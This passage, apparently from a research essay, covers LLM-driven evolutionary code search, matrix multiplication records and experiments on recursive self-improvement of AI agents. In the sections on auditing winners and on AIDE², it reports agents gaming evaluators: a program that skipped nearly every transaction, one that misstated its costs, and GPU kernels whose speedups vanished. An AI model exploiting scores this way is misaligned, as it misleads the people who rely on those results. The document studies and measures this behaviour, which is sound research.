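For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a solution, instead of the solution itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and starts from the best solution found so far. Early in the search, the most successful programs make large improvements, while later ones make fine adjustments. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched solutions were probably already optimal, and many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve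 found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous best.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested the effect on two problems, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres, repeating each test three times. In the version without evolution, the model always received the same starting program, which is close to independent sampling. This version did clearly worse than the full system on both problems, as did the version without background material in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when the system used only a small language model and when it could change only one function. The search therefore helped on these two problems, but both benefit from long refinement, so the result may not carry over to others.

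### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. A faster method is a list of R products that satisfies

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{R} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Here L_s(A) and R_s(B) are weighted sums of the entries of A and B, respectively, and P_s is a fixed matrix that determines where to add their product. The aim is to find weights that work for every A and B with the smallest possible R.

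In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be nested, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so multiplying two of them this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

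| Year | Method | Multiplications | Numbers it works for | Can be nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Winograd | 48 | All ordinary numbers | No |
| 1969 | Strassen | 49 | All | Yes |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | All in which one can divide by 2 | Yes |

MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method, in the first row, already needed only 48 multiplications. The usual claim that nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years therefore needs a caveat. Winograd's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is false for matrices, so it cannot be nested. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning, found a method with 47 multiplications that can be nested, as cp4space's *Matrix multiplication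 update* notes, but it works only in two-element arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It made 15 successive edits to this program, changing the optimizer, the starting values and the loss function, among other things. One edit added a penalty that pushed the weights toward multiples of one half, so that rounding would give an exact method. The evolved programs improved the record for 13 other matrix shapes. For 3-by-3 matrices, they only matched the known record of 23 multiplications.

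The small difference grows when the methods are applied to nested blocks. The 4,096-by-4,096 matrices from Leiserson's lecture can be divided into 4-by-4 blocks six times over. Strassen's method uses 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, multiplications, and the new one uses 48⁶, or 12.2 billion, which is 12% fewer. Both methods need many extra additions, so the saving in running time may be smaller or vanish.

Later work has made the method with 48 multiplications more useful but has not reduced the count to 47. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the other operations, mainly additions, to 204. The record catalogue in the University of Lille's *Description of fast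 matrix multiplication algorithm* still lists 48 as the best.

48 products may not be the minimum. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as the best proved lower limit, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an open problem that probably has a solution. But the known 48-product method gives little help in finding a better one. A common local search changes two products at a time while keeping the total correct. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that no such change is possible here, and that any essentially different method with 48 products differs in at least four of them. A search would have to change several products at once or start from a different method.

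### Tuning an old proof and finding a new one

For very large n-by-n matrices, the usual measure is the exponent ω, the lowest power of n to which the work can be reduced. Nesting a 4-by-4 method with R multiplications gives an exponent of log₄ R, which is 2.807 when R is 49 and 2.792 when R is 48. Mathematicians had already reached 2.371339 with an indirect proof that a better method exists, though the proof is useless in practice. The last step of that proof is a large numerical optimization, in which every valid solution gives an upper limit on ω.

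Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, measured two of the sources of gain separately. They first restated the optimization to use 7 million adjustable values instead of about 25,000, and solved it with methods from machine learning. This lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved their optimization program, which lowered the limit by another 0.000065, to 2.371177. The restatement and the new solver accounted for about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve for the rest.

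On October 2, OpenAI's models used a different argument to prove that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof uses a theory of Strassen's that compares multiplication problems with one another. The drop from 2.371177 is about 750 times as large as the whole improvement in August. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that several mathematicians have since reproduced the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

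That settles the question for very large matrices but not for small ones. The November proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices the minimum is only 12, far below the minimum of 34 already known for methods that can be nested.

### Simple baselines for 20 dollars

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most independent tests use similar systems. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open system designed to need few samples. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which language models are worth calling. Its developers reported record results with as few as 150 samples.

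*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared it with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The first baseline was independent sampling. The second, sequential sampling, writes 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of quality, and puts them into the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts again from scratch.

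Of the nine problems, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied on two. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The table shows four of the nine problems. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The circle problem is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest total radius.

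| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.632 |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 | 0.0334 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons. The last row also shows that a $20 search can fall far short of a record. AlphaEvolve's budget was unknown but probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so either could explain its lead there. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at higher budgets, and cite a later study of automated proofs in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

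Improvements that come from hints in the prompt can easily be mistaken for the effect of a better search. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which suggests arrangements and optimization tools for the circle problem, but in one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because the prompt's writers had chosen them to address ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

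### Restating the problem

Roughly speaking, the uncertainty inequality limits how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform can both become nonnegative and stay that way. Mathematicians want to know the exact limit. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on it, and the search looks for the function that gives the lowest bound.

AlphaEvolve and the other methods built their functions from the first four terms of a series, as mathematicians had done. All of these methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Reformulating the problem lowered the bound by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

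Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the radius of each circle to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. As with random search in the architecture spaces of 2019, the choice of space limited the best possible result, and quite different strategies reached that limit. People restated the inequality, but a system that could rewrite its own problem statement might make such gains too. It would need an evaluator that still checks solutions against the original problem.

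### Many short runs or a few long ones

In their September study, Oved and colleagues also tested how the length of a run affects the results. They ran three searches 40 times each on each of five tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for 200 rounds per run. OpenEvolve is a public imitation of AlphaEvolve, AdaEvolve adjusts its search to recent progress, and EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing programs.

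The best way to divide a budget between the number of runs and their length varied widely. One task, PRISM, involves assigning language models to processors. With a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best on PRISM with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. With the full budget, EvoX did best when it stopped each run after 60 rounds. But a single EvoX run averaged 26.254 on this task and the best of forty scored 26.256, so longer runs could hardly improve the score.

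The ranking changed on the Heilbronn problem, as it had on the task of planning data broadcasts. AdaEvolve was ahead when each search had one run, but EvoX was ahead when each had forty.

### Counting tokens and checking the winners

Most comparisons of evolutionary search with independent sampling have each method generate the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favors evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs. Each new program therefore uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling produces nearly six times as many programs.

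With equal token budgets, evolution's lead over sampling was 5% or less for 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and in one of these sampling was slightly ahead. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. Comparing the methods at equal token budgets instead of equal numbers of programs reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%, and increased the number of pairs with a lead of 5% or less only from 11 to 12.

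Checking the winning programs mattered more. Before the audit, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as sampling on scheduling database transactions, but its winner was the program that skips nearly every transaction. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. On another task, a program that misstated its costs had raised EvoX's ratio from 1.05 to 1.08.

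Evolution is especially vulnerable to such flaws because it copies whatever scores well. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick, as did more than a third of all candidates. Independent samples can also exploit them, but a trick found in one sample does not spread to others.

The audit also affects a finding from September. AdaEvolve did best on the scheduling task with runs of 40 rounds. This looked like early saturation because the search had found the trick early, and no program without the trick could then score higher. Further rounds might still have improved the legitimate schedules.

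### Why the margins may be too small

The comparison stops when the independent samples run out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what evolution used. By then, sampling had mostly leveled off. The last doubling of samples added nothing on the circle problem, 0.4% on two other tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast, the broadcast task. Evolution's curves were still rising, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds.

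A longer search helps most on problems like the Heilbronn problem, where moving one point changes many triangles at once and a good arrangement can be improved through a long series of small adjustments. Each independent sample starts from scratch. Matrix multiplication, for which AlphaEvolve made 15 edits, seems to be the same type of problem.

A small percentage gain can also be important in problems like the circle problem, where nearly all the progress that makes a result publishable comes in the last few percent. GPT-5 mini's independent samples reached a total radius of about 2.53 on that problem, and EvoX reached 2.636, or 4% more. AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by 0.07%.

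The margin also depends on the language model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about the same results as GPT-5 mini on the two mathematical problems. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution led by 30% on average, and its lead on Cloudcast rose from about zero to more than 50%. Nobody has yet explained this difference, so a value of C for a search method means little unless the model and task are specified.

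Better search rules can still save money. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CostAda, a system that divides each gain by the tokens used to get it and spends more tokens on the directions with higher returns. Across eight tasks and two language models, CostAda had the best final result in all 16 cases, and in 13 it reached the best competitor's final quality with half the budget or less. Zhang and colleagues also prove a worst-case result for search over K directions, where one needs 1/κ as many tokens as the others. A rule that ignores this difference may achieve only about 1/K + 1/κ of the possible gain, which is 27% for ten directions and a sixfold difference.

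More elaborate procedures do not always help. Smith built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code, test it and explain any surprise. It wrote a program for finding short DNA patterns that was more accurate than a standard tool and 11 times as fast. Smith then published a plan for an experiment and compared ten versions of the agent with repeated single answers from the same model. Seven versions failed to beat the single answers. The full procedure did worse than the single answers and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version saw only the problem, the required format and its last attempt, so only a little feedback was useful. The experiment covered one task, and the agents could look up known methods online.

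### Uses outside Google

AlphaEvolve's users judge it by whether it improves what they already have. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from a year of wider use, beyond the company's own chips and models. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which helps the sequencing company PacBio and cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also raised the share of cases in which a neural network for planning power grids finds workable solutions from 14% to more than 88%. With AlphaEvolve, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4%, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its molecular simulations about four times as fast.

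These are the company's own figures, and it chose which to publish. They are good evidence that evaluators exist for many practical problems and that existing solutions can often be improved. A 10.4% gain over an already optimized route planner is valuable whichever part of the system produced it. But the figures provide little evidence about C, because each result is compared with an older solution rather than with independent samples from the same model.

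### When the proposer improves

The circle problem gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps. GPT-5 mini needed an evolutionary search to get from about 2.53 to 2.636. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, independent samples from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 with 2,000 programs, a quarter as many as GPT-5 mini had. The prompts and time limits may have differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the stronger model seems to have closed about 95% of the gap without any feedback between programs.

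The remaining 0.004 is more than twice AlphaEvolve's lead over the previous record. Sequential sampling, the simplest form of feedback, gained nearly all of that 0.004 with the same model, so feedback still helped at the end.

With stronger models, part of the search also happens inside a single run. OpenAI's October results in mathematics mostly came from a single agent, without a database of competing programs. Such an agent can still try an approach and revise it when it fails, as in sequential sampling, but the model selects what to keep from earlier attempts. Removing the outer loop would therefore no longer give independent sampling. To measure C for these agents, researchers would also have to remove the feedback within the run.

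## Recursion: searches that improve the searcher

In most of the searches so far, people supplied the better models. With recursion, the search itself improves the searcher that runs the next round.

Let Q(S) be how well a searcher S does ordinary tasks at a fixed budget, and let R(S) be the improvement S makes at a fixed budget when its task is to improve a searcher. If S′ is the searcher that S produces, recursion requires

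$$R(S') > R(S)$$

and not merely Q(S′) > Q(S). In the same way, a programmer can get better at writing programs without getting better at teaching programmers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that even a steady supply of better agents does not establish a better ability to improve them. Most experiments measure only Q.

A searcher built on a language model can change at three levels. The harness loop rewrites the code around the model, which takes hours or days per round. The weights loop retrains the model, which takes weeks or months for a large one. The hardware loop improves the computing system the model runs on, from kernels to data centers and chips, and a new chip takes years.

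In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classified 1,250 papers on the subject. Nearly all of them study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which the process converges because a fixed outside evaluator determines what counts as better. A system that also rewrites its own standard of success has no fixed evaluator to make it converge. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has worked best where the evaluator is most reliable, as with proof checkers.

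### Optimizers that train themselves

Eurisko was an attempt at recursion with rules of thumb around 1980. Learned optimizers such as VeLO later allowed a cleaner test of recursion in the weights loop. A learned optimizer is itself a neural network, so an optimizer has to train it, and that optimizer can also be learned.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), a finished learned optimizer trained a new one about as well as a hand-tuned setup using Adam did. Its performance held up for 10,000 steps, the length of the training runs the first optimizer had learned from. Further training made the new optimizer worse.

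Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam from the training process. They started ten optimizers with random weights and let them train one another on 500,000 processor cores for ten days. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that was training it. Progress was slow at first, because random optimizers hardly train anything, and sped up as the optimizers improved. By the end, the learned optimizers beat Adam on the training tasks, even with Adam's step size tuned for each task.

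This is a positive feedback loop, but it began with optimizers that were nearly useless and so had a lot of room to improve. Metz and colleagues do not report a run in which Adam trained the same population, so the size of the feedback is unknown. The loop did not carry over to a larger system. *VeLO* (2022) reports that its optimizer could train other learned optimizers to a limited degree, sometimes better than the usual methods. But training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks the optimizer had learned from, the results tended to become unstable, and the paper calls self-improving optimizers "currently out of reach."

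### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Changing a harness is much cheaper than training a model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for several better versions of a given program and returns the best. They then applied the improver to its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

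Here L is the language model, I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. The main task was to recover a hidden rule from noisy strings of bits. With GPT-4, average scores on new instances rose over the first three rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they fell. GPT-3.5 sometimes damaged the improver's code, and the damaged version then made the next change. Mixtral's changes were mostly small and harmless, and its scores fell more gradually.

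One improver from the GPT-4 runs also did better than the original on five new tasks, which is a gain in Q. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, up from the original's 21.2%, and 22.1% on an assignment problem, up from 20.6%. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at ordinary tasks need not be better at improving itself, and that their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

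*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that modifies a whole coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate model reviews the agent's failures and proposes a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of the software bugs in a sample from SWE-bench, a standard test, compared with 20% for the first agent. The scores rose in steps, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

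| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, a multi-language coding test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row isolates the effect of recursion. An improver that never changed achieved 19 points of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench, with progress tapering off early, and self-modification added the other 11. Choosing parents more broadly than "the best so far" added about as much as recursion did, so the search strategy was about equally important. The most direct sign of a better improver is that 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

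These versions had equal numbers of rounds but not equal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run with the fixed improver about $10,000, so the full run's budget would have covered two fixed-improver runs, with the better result kept. The harness also transferred unevenly. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. On Polyglot, where the search had used a different model, the evolved agent scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely above the starting agent's 35.6%.

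Self-modification could help here because editing an agent is a coding task, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by putting the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that the agent can edit in full. They also measured R directly by freezing an improver, letting it produce 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, and recording how much the best of them gained over the starting agent.

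The task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver and Darwin Gödel Machine improvers that had evolved on other tasks typically gained nothing in 50 attempts. Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots gained substantially, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. This is the clearest evidence that an improver can become better at improving. But the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from fixing the format. Zhang and colleagues do not consider self-accelerating improvement established.

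### A hundred versions of a research agent

The most thorough experiment so far comes from Weco AI, a company that sells research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) presented AIDE², which has two nested searches. In the inner search, a research agent gets some code, a score to improve and a fixed dollar budget, and returns its best solution. In the outer search, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

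Each new version works on tasks from three families: training machine learning models, solving combinatorial puzzles and improving agents' harnesses. While it works, it has access only to a public score. Its grade is its average score on private data, and the outer search keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Because every version has the same budget, a higher grade has to come from using the money better. Hiding the grade was useful, because about a quarter of the working rewrites that the search rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

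The main run produced 100 versions in eight days. The search accepted seven rewrites, the last of them version 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which humans had developed over two years, scored 0.749. One repeat run accepted two rewrites and another accepted four.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. By the 1/K rule for records, 99 rewrites that were only as good as the original would set about 4.2 new records on average through noise alone (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100). The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four.

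| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The improvements over version 0 are clearly real. Version 85 also scores far above the human-built agent on two benchmarks, but its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. The human-built agent is also an uneven standard, since it scored slightly below version 0 on the programming contests.

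Most of the gain came in the first half of the run. Between versions 47 and 85, only the programming contest score rose noticeably. The two versions scored about the same on research code, and version 47 scored slightly higher on the other two benchmarks. On weather forecasting, both versions found the same kind of change in every run and reached almost identical scores, which suggests that they had made all the improvement they could reach.

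Version 0 always built on its best solution and put its entire history into every prompt. Version 85 switched among five styles of solution, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tried a different style on its best result. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for experiments. Some of the new code had no effect. For example, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck never changed which solution the agent chose.

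Score-gaming also fell, although the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels in isolation, then put the kernels into complete training programs. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its apparent speedup. The gaming rate was 55% for version 0, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, and version 85's lead over the human-built agent is about three. Nobody has determined which rewrites were responsible.

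### The ignition test

In the main run, the human-built agent made all the rewrites. The research agent improved but never took over the outer search, so the seven accepted rewrites are a case of stacking. They show that Q rose, but they do not test R.

Srikanth and colleagues tested R separately, in what they call the ignition test. They started six new 50-step runs from version 47. Version 47 proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent did in the other three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps with version 47 and about 40 with the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

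This tests compounding directly because only the improver differs, while the starting agent, the tasks and the number of steps stay the same. The data are compatible with two outcomes. Improved agents may be no better than the human-built one as improvers, in which case promoting them gains nothing and the outer search will saturate like any other. Or version 47 may reach the same grade in half the steps, in which case each round of improvement would make the next one take fewer steps.

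The test may also have left too little room for improvement. In the main run, the human-built agent had already raised version 47's successors to a grade of 0.778. If grades much above 0.78 are hard to reach on these tasks, a good improver and a mediocre one will end at about the same grade and can differ only in how fast they reach it.

A decisive version would need many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

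$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where s is the standard deviation of the results. If final grades vary by 0.01 from run to run, which is only an assumption, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 64 runs per group. At the pace of the main run, each would last about four days, so the 128 runs would add up to more than 500 days of running time, though many could run at once.

The tasks would have to be hard enough that neither group reaches a plateau, and the final agents would need testing on separate benchmarks. Counting the improver's compute as well as the number of steps would keep an improver that uses a lot of compute from looking efficient. The best agent from version 47's group would then have to run the outer search better than version 47 did, and this pattern would have to continue for several generations.

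### Feedback through Google's computers

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, some of those programs make Google's computers more efficient, and the computers train the next Gemini. In one project, AlphaEvolve looked for a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel, the same kind of choice as in Leiserson's example. Engineers had written the existing rule by hand. The search used half of the matrix shapes Google's developers had run and kept the other half for testing. According to Novikov and colleagues, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

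By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

To see how much a 1% saving feeds back, suppose that a normal round of search makes training 1% more efficient, and that 1% more computing makes the next round 1% more productive. The second assumption is generous, since doubling the effort of a search rarely doubles its gain. The next round then yields 1.01% instead of 1%. The extra 0.01 points are one hundredth of the gain that made them possible. If every round returned 1% of the previous gain in this way, the original gain would grow to

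$$1\% \times (1 + 0.01 + 0.01^2 + \cdots) = \frac{1\%}{1 - 0.01} = 1.0101\%$$

Feedback of this size has little effect. A return of 10% per round would add 11% to the original gain, a return of 50% would double it, and a return of 90% would make it ten times as large. The efficiency gain lasts, so it helps every later round. But even if improvements never became harder to find, ten rounds with this feedback would improve efficiency by 10.98%, compared with 10.46% without it.

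Finding savings in more places can increase the feedback. AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The formula reduces the number of machines that have run out of memory while their processors are idle, or the reverse, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. If all of this capacity went to the same purpose as the training savings, the two together would provide about 1.7% more computing. AlphaEvolve also made a version of the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster, but that version was for running a finished model, so the speedup reduces the computing needed to propose candidates more than the computing needed for training.

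Chip improvements offer larger gains but take longer. AlphaEvolve's first contribution to Google's TPUs removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, though other design software also caught them later in the process. Novikov and colleagues reported that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs and had built one of AlphaEvolve's unusual circuits into the silicon. They did not say how much faster the chips became. A search that accounted for a tenth of a doubling in chip speed would supply about 7% more computing per chip. That is several times the training and scheduling gains combined, but it would arrive only after years of design and manufacturing.

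Savings in human time may matter more than savings in computing. Tuning the Gemini kernel took days instead of months of engineering, and a search for better rules on what to keep in a cache took two days instead of months. If engineers' time limits the next improvement, the feedback from such tasks is much stronger than a 1% saving suggests. People still had to choose the problems and build the evaluators, however.

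In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and the feedback loops as months long. They also proposed training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would connect the hardware loop to the weights loop. This could raise the feedback well above 1%, because a better proposer can improve every later search, including searches unrelated to kernels or chips. No published experiment has measured the size of this effect.

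## Where agents stop and people continue: machine learning research as the test

AI models can build their own successors only if AI agents can do machine learning research. Several groups have compared agents with people on the same research problems. Agents usually make faster progress at first, but people overtake them later. Whether returns compound depends on where agents stop making progress and how much further a stronger model gets.

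### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. Both work at METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. In their model, people can reach every apple on the tree, though slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lowest share λ. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements, the share of apples still on the tree is

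$$e^{-r_H x_H}\left(1-\lambda+\lambda e^{-r_A x_A}\right)$$

In the brackets, 1 − λ is the share above the agent's reach, and the last term is what remains of the share within reach. Spending on the agent shrinks only that last term. A second run of the same agent adds little because the first has already taken most of what the agent can reach. A stronger AI model has a higher λ, so it makes quick progress again until it has picked the newly reachable apples. Here, each new AI model causes a single jump, after which people continue at their old rate, whereas in most economic models of automated research, better AI speeds up progress permanently.

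The best plan is to spend on the agent first and switch to people when the next dollar would achieve as much with either. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the switching point:

$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H}$$

Earlier spending on people cancels out of this formula. The amount worth spending on an agent is the same whether people have worked on the algorithm for a week or for years, although the agent will find less in the second case. Earlier spending on agents remains in the formula, so if a similar agent has already worked on the algorithm, spending more may not be worthwhile.

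### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. As an invented case, suppose that people make an algorithm 1% faster for every $2,500, and that an agent with x dollars makes it 1.2 × (1 − e^(−x/800)) percent faster. This is the apple-picking curve for an agent that can reach improvements worth 1.2% in total. The horizon x* is the solution of

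$$1.2\left(1-e^{-x^*/800}\right)=\frac{x^*}{2500}$$

which is about $2,920.

| Budget | Agent's gain (%) | People's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| $2,000 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| $2,920 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| $5,000 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| $10,000 | 1.20 | 4.00 |

A second agent run with another $2,920 would add only 0.03%, while people would add another 1.17%.

The horizon is just below $3,000, which is what 1.2% costs at human rates. Halving the agent's costs would raise the horizon only to about $2,998, but doubling the most the agent can find, to 2.4%, would raise it to about $6,000. In this case, the horizon mainly measures how much the agent can find at all.

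Using the agent saves about $1,140, which is less than the horizon. After about $1,060, when the agent has gained 0.88%, another dollar spent on it is worth less than a dollar spent on people. People would have needed $2,200 for the same gain. If an agent were ahead of people at every budget, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be undefined. AI research would then be automated by many definitions.

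### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records lowered the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The first 77 records together made training 31 times as fast. METR sorted them by the depth and origin of their ideas. Shallow and moderate changes contributed a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deep ones. One shallow change, adopting a newly released software library for attention, made training 30% faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. People also used the easier ideas first, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

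That early invention was Muon, an optimizer from October 2024 that cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It works on the matrix of updates for a whole layer. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the update pushes in each of several independent directions. Muon makes them roughly equal by applying a polynomial several times, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. In one version, each step replaces a singular value x with 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which takes 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.999.

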